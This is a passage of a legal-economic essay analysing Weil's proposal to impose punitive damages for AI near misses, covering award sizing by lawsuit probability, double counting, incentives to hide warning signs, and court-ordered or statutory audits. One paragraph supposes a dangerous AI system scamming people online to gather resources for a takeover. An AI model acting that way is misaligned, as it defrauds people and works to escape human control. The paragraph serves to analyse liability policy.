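### Dividing by the chance of a lawsuit

A tax on every deployment could simply equal the expected loss, which is $2 billion in Weil's example. An award has to be larger, because the developer pays it only if a near miss occurs and the victims win in court. If q is the probability of that happening and N is the expected catastrophic loss, the developer expects to pay for the whole risk only if

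q × award = N, so award = N ÷ q

With q at 10%, the award is $2 billion ÷ 0.10, or $20 billion.

The ratio method for lost chances follows the same logic, since it increases the awards to families who can sue until those awards add up to the whole harm. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have long argued for adjusting punitive damages in this way whenever wrongdoers might escape liability. Weil agrees, but he conceded to AXRP that courts had not followed their advice.

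The resemblance ends when q is very small. Deaths caused by negligence are a subset of the deaths that lead to claims, so a family can never receive more than full damages under the ratio method. Near misses and catastrophes are separate events, and either can be more common. At a q of 10%, there is one catastrophe for every 50 successful near-miss lawsuits, so the award would be $20 billion, a fiftieth of the catastrophe's $1 trillion cost. At a q of 0.1%, there are two catastrophes for every successful lawsuit, so the award would have to be $2 trillion, twice the cost of the catastrophe.

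No developer could pay that. If $20 billion is the most that a company and its insurers can find, Weil's example works only when q is at least 10%. This agrees with his calculation that punitive damages can cover harms up to the largest insurable sum multiplied by the number of warning shots per catastrophe, which gives 50 × $20 billion, or $1 trillion. Weil would let a developer prove that it could buy more insurance, and one that could find $100 billion could pay the award at a q as low as 2%. If q is lower than the developer's funds can cover, the developer is judgment-proof again, this time in the near-miss lawsuit.

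### What Weil's formula does with q

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines CT as the total *expected* harm that a court could compensate. Under that definition, his general formula gives the same $20 billion. His shortcut, which counts only the harm already done, brings the award back to $2 billion.

The definition also works if near misses vary in size. In this example CT is $1 million, so the developer pays $2,000 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensatory damages, and it expects to pay $1 million in compensatory damages.

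Weil justifies the shortcut by saying that the developer will presumably withdraw a system after it fails. But the developer decides whether to deploy it before anyone knows whether it will fail, so the shortcut is accurate only when q is close to 100%.

Even under the original definition, the developer pays too little if some victims never win damages. Suppose 20% of such deployments injured people, and half of those incidents led to successful lawsuits. Then q would still be 10%, but CT would be $2 million, and the developer would expect to pay only half the cost of the risk. CT should include only harm for which victims would recover damages.

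### Charging for the same risk twice

A single deployment could also lead to several lawsuits. If each jury awards the full $2 billion, the developer may pay far more than the risk was worth.

| Average number of successful lawsuits per deployment | Award that charges for the risk once | Average total if every award is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
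| 5 | $400 million | $10 billion |

Loss-of-chance cases rarely have this problem, because a patient dies only once. Weil's formula is meant to avoid it by dividing N among the plaintiffs, but the shortcut of counting harm already done makes the total payout depend on the order of the lawsuits. The first 100 participants to sue would collect the whole $2 billion. If another 100 with equal injuries sued later, the jury would count $20 million of harm and award them half of N, or $1 billion. A third group would get about $667 million. By then the developer would have paid almost $3.7 billion for a $2 billion risk, and each new group would add to the payout.

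A judge could prevent this by combining the cases or holding the money until everyone had sued. A simpler solution is to fix CT at the harm a reasonable developer would have expected before deployment. Each dollar of injury would then bring the same punitive damages no matter when the plaintiff sued, and the developer would pay the right amount on average. But the jury would have to estimate how often the system was likely to cause ordinary harm, which Weil's shortcut was meant to avoid.

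Weil would have courts consider the risk of a modified system separately. That is fair if the developer takes a new risk by releasing it. But if two juries trace the danger to the training of the same underlying model, they could make the developer pay for it twice.

### When near misses are rare or easy to prevent

Weil accepts that his plan works only if near misses are likely and the measures that prevent them also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He sees no strong reason to expect either condition to fail, but he would want other policies if one did.

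Weil told AXRP that a dangerous system need not cause thousands of near misses, as long as it would very probably cause one before it caused a catastrophe. If developers expected to pay, they might be so careful that no court ever had to make an award. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thought ten cases would be much better than one because the juries' errors would tend to average out, and Weil agreed.

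A dangerous system might give itself away. Weil suggests that one might scam people online to gather resources for a takeover and fail, or might care only about finishing a clinical trial and not mind getting caught afterward.

The evidence so far is mixed. The hacking incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 show that AI systems can cause alarming but limited harm, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident are rising. It contrasts an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy with a later lawsuit over Google's AI search results, whose false statements cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The total number of near misses could still grow if people use AI much more, but if losses rise, fewer incidents would be small enough for a developer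 to pay for.

The other condition fails if developers remove the faults that get them sued and leave the more dangerous ones alone. Weil's formula is designed to make this pointless. If a developer reduces ordinary harm without reducing N, it faces fewer lawsuits but pays more in each, so its expected punitive damages stay the same.

That protection depends on the developer's ability to pay. Suppose the developer cuts q from 10% to 1% by suppressing near misses, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The correct award rises from $20 billion to $200 billion, but the developer can still pay only $20 billion. Its expected payment falls from $2 billion to $200 million, so hiding the warning signs saves it $1.8 billion. The fraction EP ÷ EA in Weil's formula does not fix this. It raises awards for plaintiffs whose injuries are closely tied to the catastrophic risk, but if every injury is equally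 weakly tied to that risk, EP equals EA and the award is unchanged.

A developer can also lower q by making harm harder to trace. Ramakrishnan compares a company that runs a model on its own computers, and can keep records of how people use it, with one that releases the model for anyone to download. After a cyberattack, victims would find it harder to prove that the attacker had used the downloadable model, so the riskier choice can carry less liability. He also argues that companies have a reason to avoid testing, because a record of known dangers could expose them to punitive damages. Awards in the billions would make both problems worse.

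A very large award might even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may gamble on projects that could earn enough to save it. An AI developer waiting to find out whether it owes $20 billion would be tempted to do the same, perhaps by racing to build a more powerful system.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model a similar policy, in which companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents because nobody could pay in full for an extreme one. They find that the policy can increase social welfare by discouraging companies from giving AI too much autonomy, even if it reduces spending on research. It can also produce the right amount of research into AI's risks in general, but it cannot fully do so for research aimed specifically at extreme risks. In the version published in the *Economic Journal*, they conclude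 that regulation limiting those risks can work better. Their result supports Weil if the same precautions prevent both small accidents and catastrophes, and otherwise it supports his critics.

### Making the developer pay for an audit

The medical monitoring cases suggest a more modest remedy. After a near miss, a court could make the developer pay for an independent investigation, further tests and repairs to whatever had gone wrong. As in *Ayers*, the probability of harm would help decide whether the work was reasonable, but the amount owed would depend on the cost of the work. Suppose an investigation costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth the money if that chance is above 0.02%, so jurors who could not choose between 0.05% and 0.2% could still agree that the developer should pay for it.

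Medical tests protect the people who sue, but an AI audit would mostly protect strangers. A court would probably have to order the audit through an injunction, which is what the residents near Atlanta requested after the Bio-Lab fire. The trial participants could meet Georgia's first requirement because they have already been injured. They would find it harder to show that further harm was imminent if the developer had withdrawn the system, though less hard if the developer still ran other systems built on the same model.

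In the closest published proposal, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injures someone and has not used competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. The money could go to the plaintiff or the government. He also suggests extra damages for failing to find and disclose harmful incidents and, after a catastrophe, personal liability for the directors and officers of a company that had not used outside investigators.

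These penalties would punish a developer for not commissioning an audit, whereas a monitoring order would make it pay for one afterward. The penalties would encourage audits before anyone is hurt, but they must be large enough to allow for q, the chance of a successful lawsuit. If regular audits cost $20 million and q is 10%, the extra damages must exceed $200 million to make the audits worthwhile. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully offset the incentives to avoid looking for danger, and wants governments to require investigations directly.

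Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed a law on July 6, 2026 requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and that California and New York have no such requirement. The audits begin in 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts. They will check compliance with the law and assess internal controls, and the public will see a summary and a redacted report.

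Six companies also agreed to audits in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since promised to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

These commitments leave less for a court to order. In a monitoring case, the plaintiff can't charge the defendant for tests that doctors would have recommended anyway. By the same reasoning, someone injured by an AI system in Illinois could not ask for the annual audit that the developer already had to undergo. She could ask for an investigation of the particular failure and for repairs, because a general compliance audit guarantees neither.

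A court remedy would also let injured people act for themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, much less than the $20 million investigation in the example. The White House accord is not binding, so a court order would matter most if a company dropped its auditors.

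Such an order would do little to make developers pay for the risks they create. If the chance of a successful lawsuit is 10%, a $20 million investigation adds only $2 million to the expected cost of deploying a system that carries a $2 billion risk.
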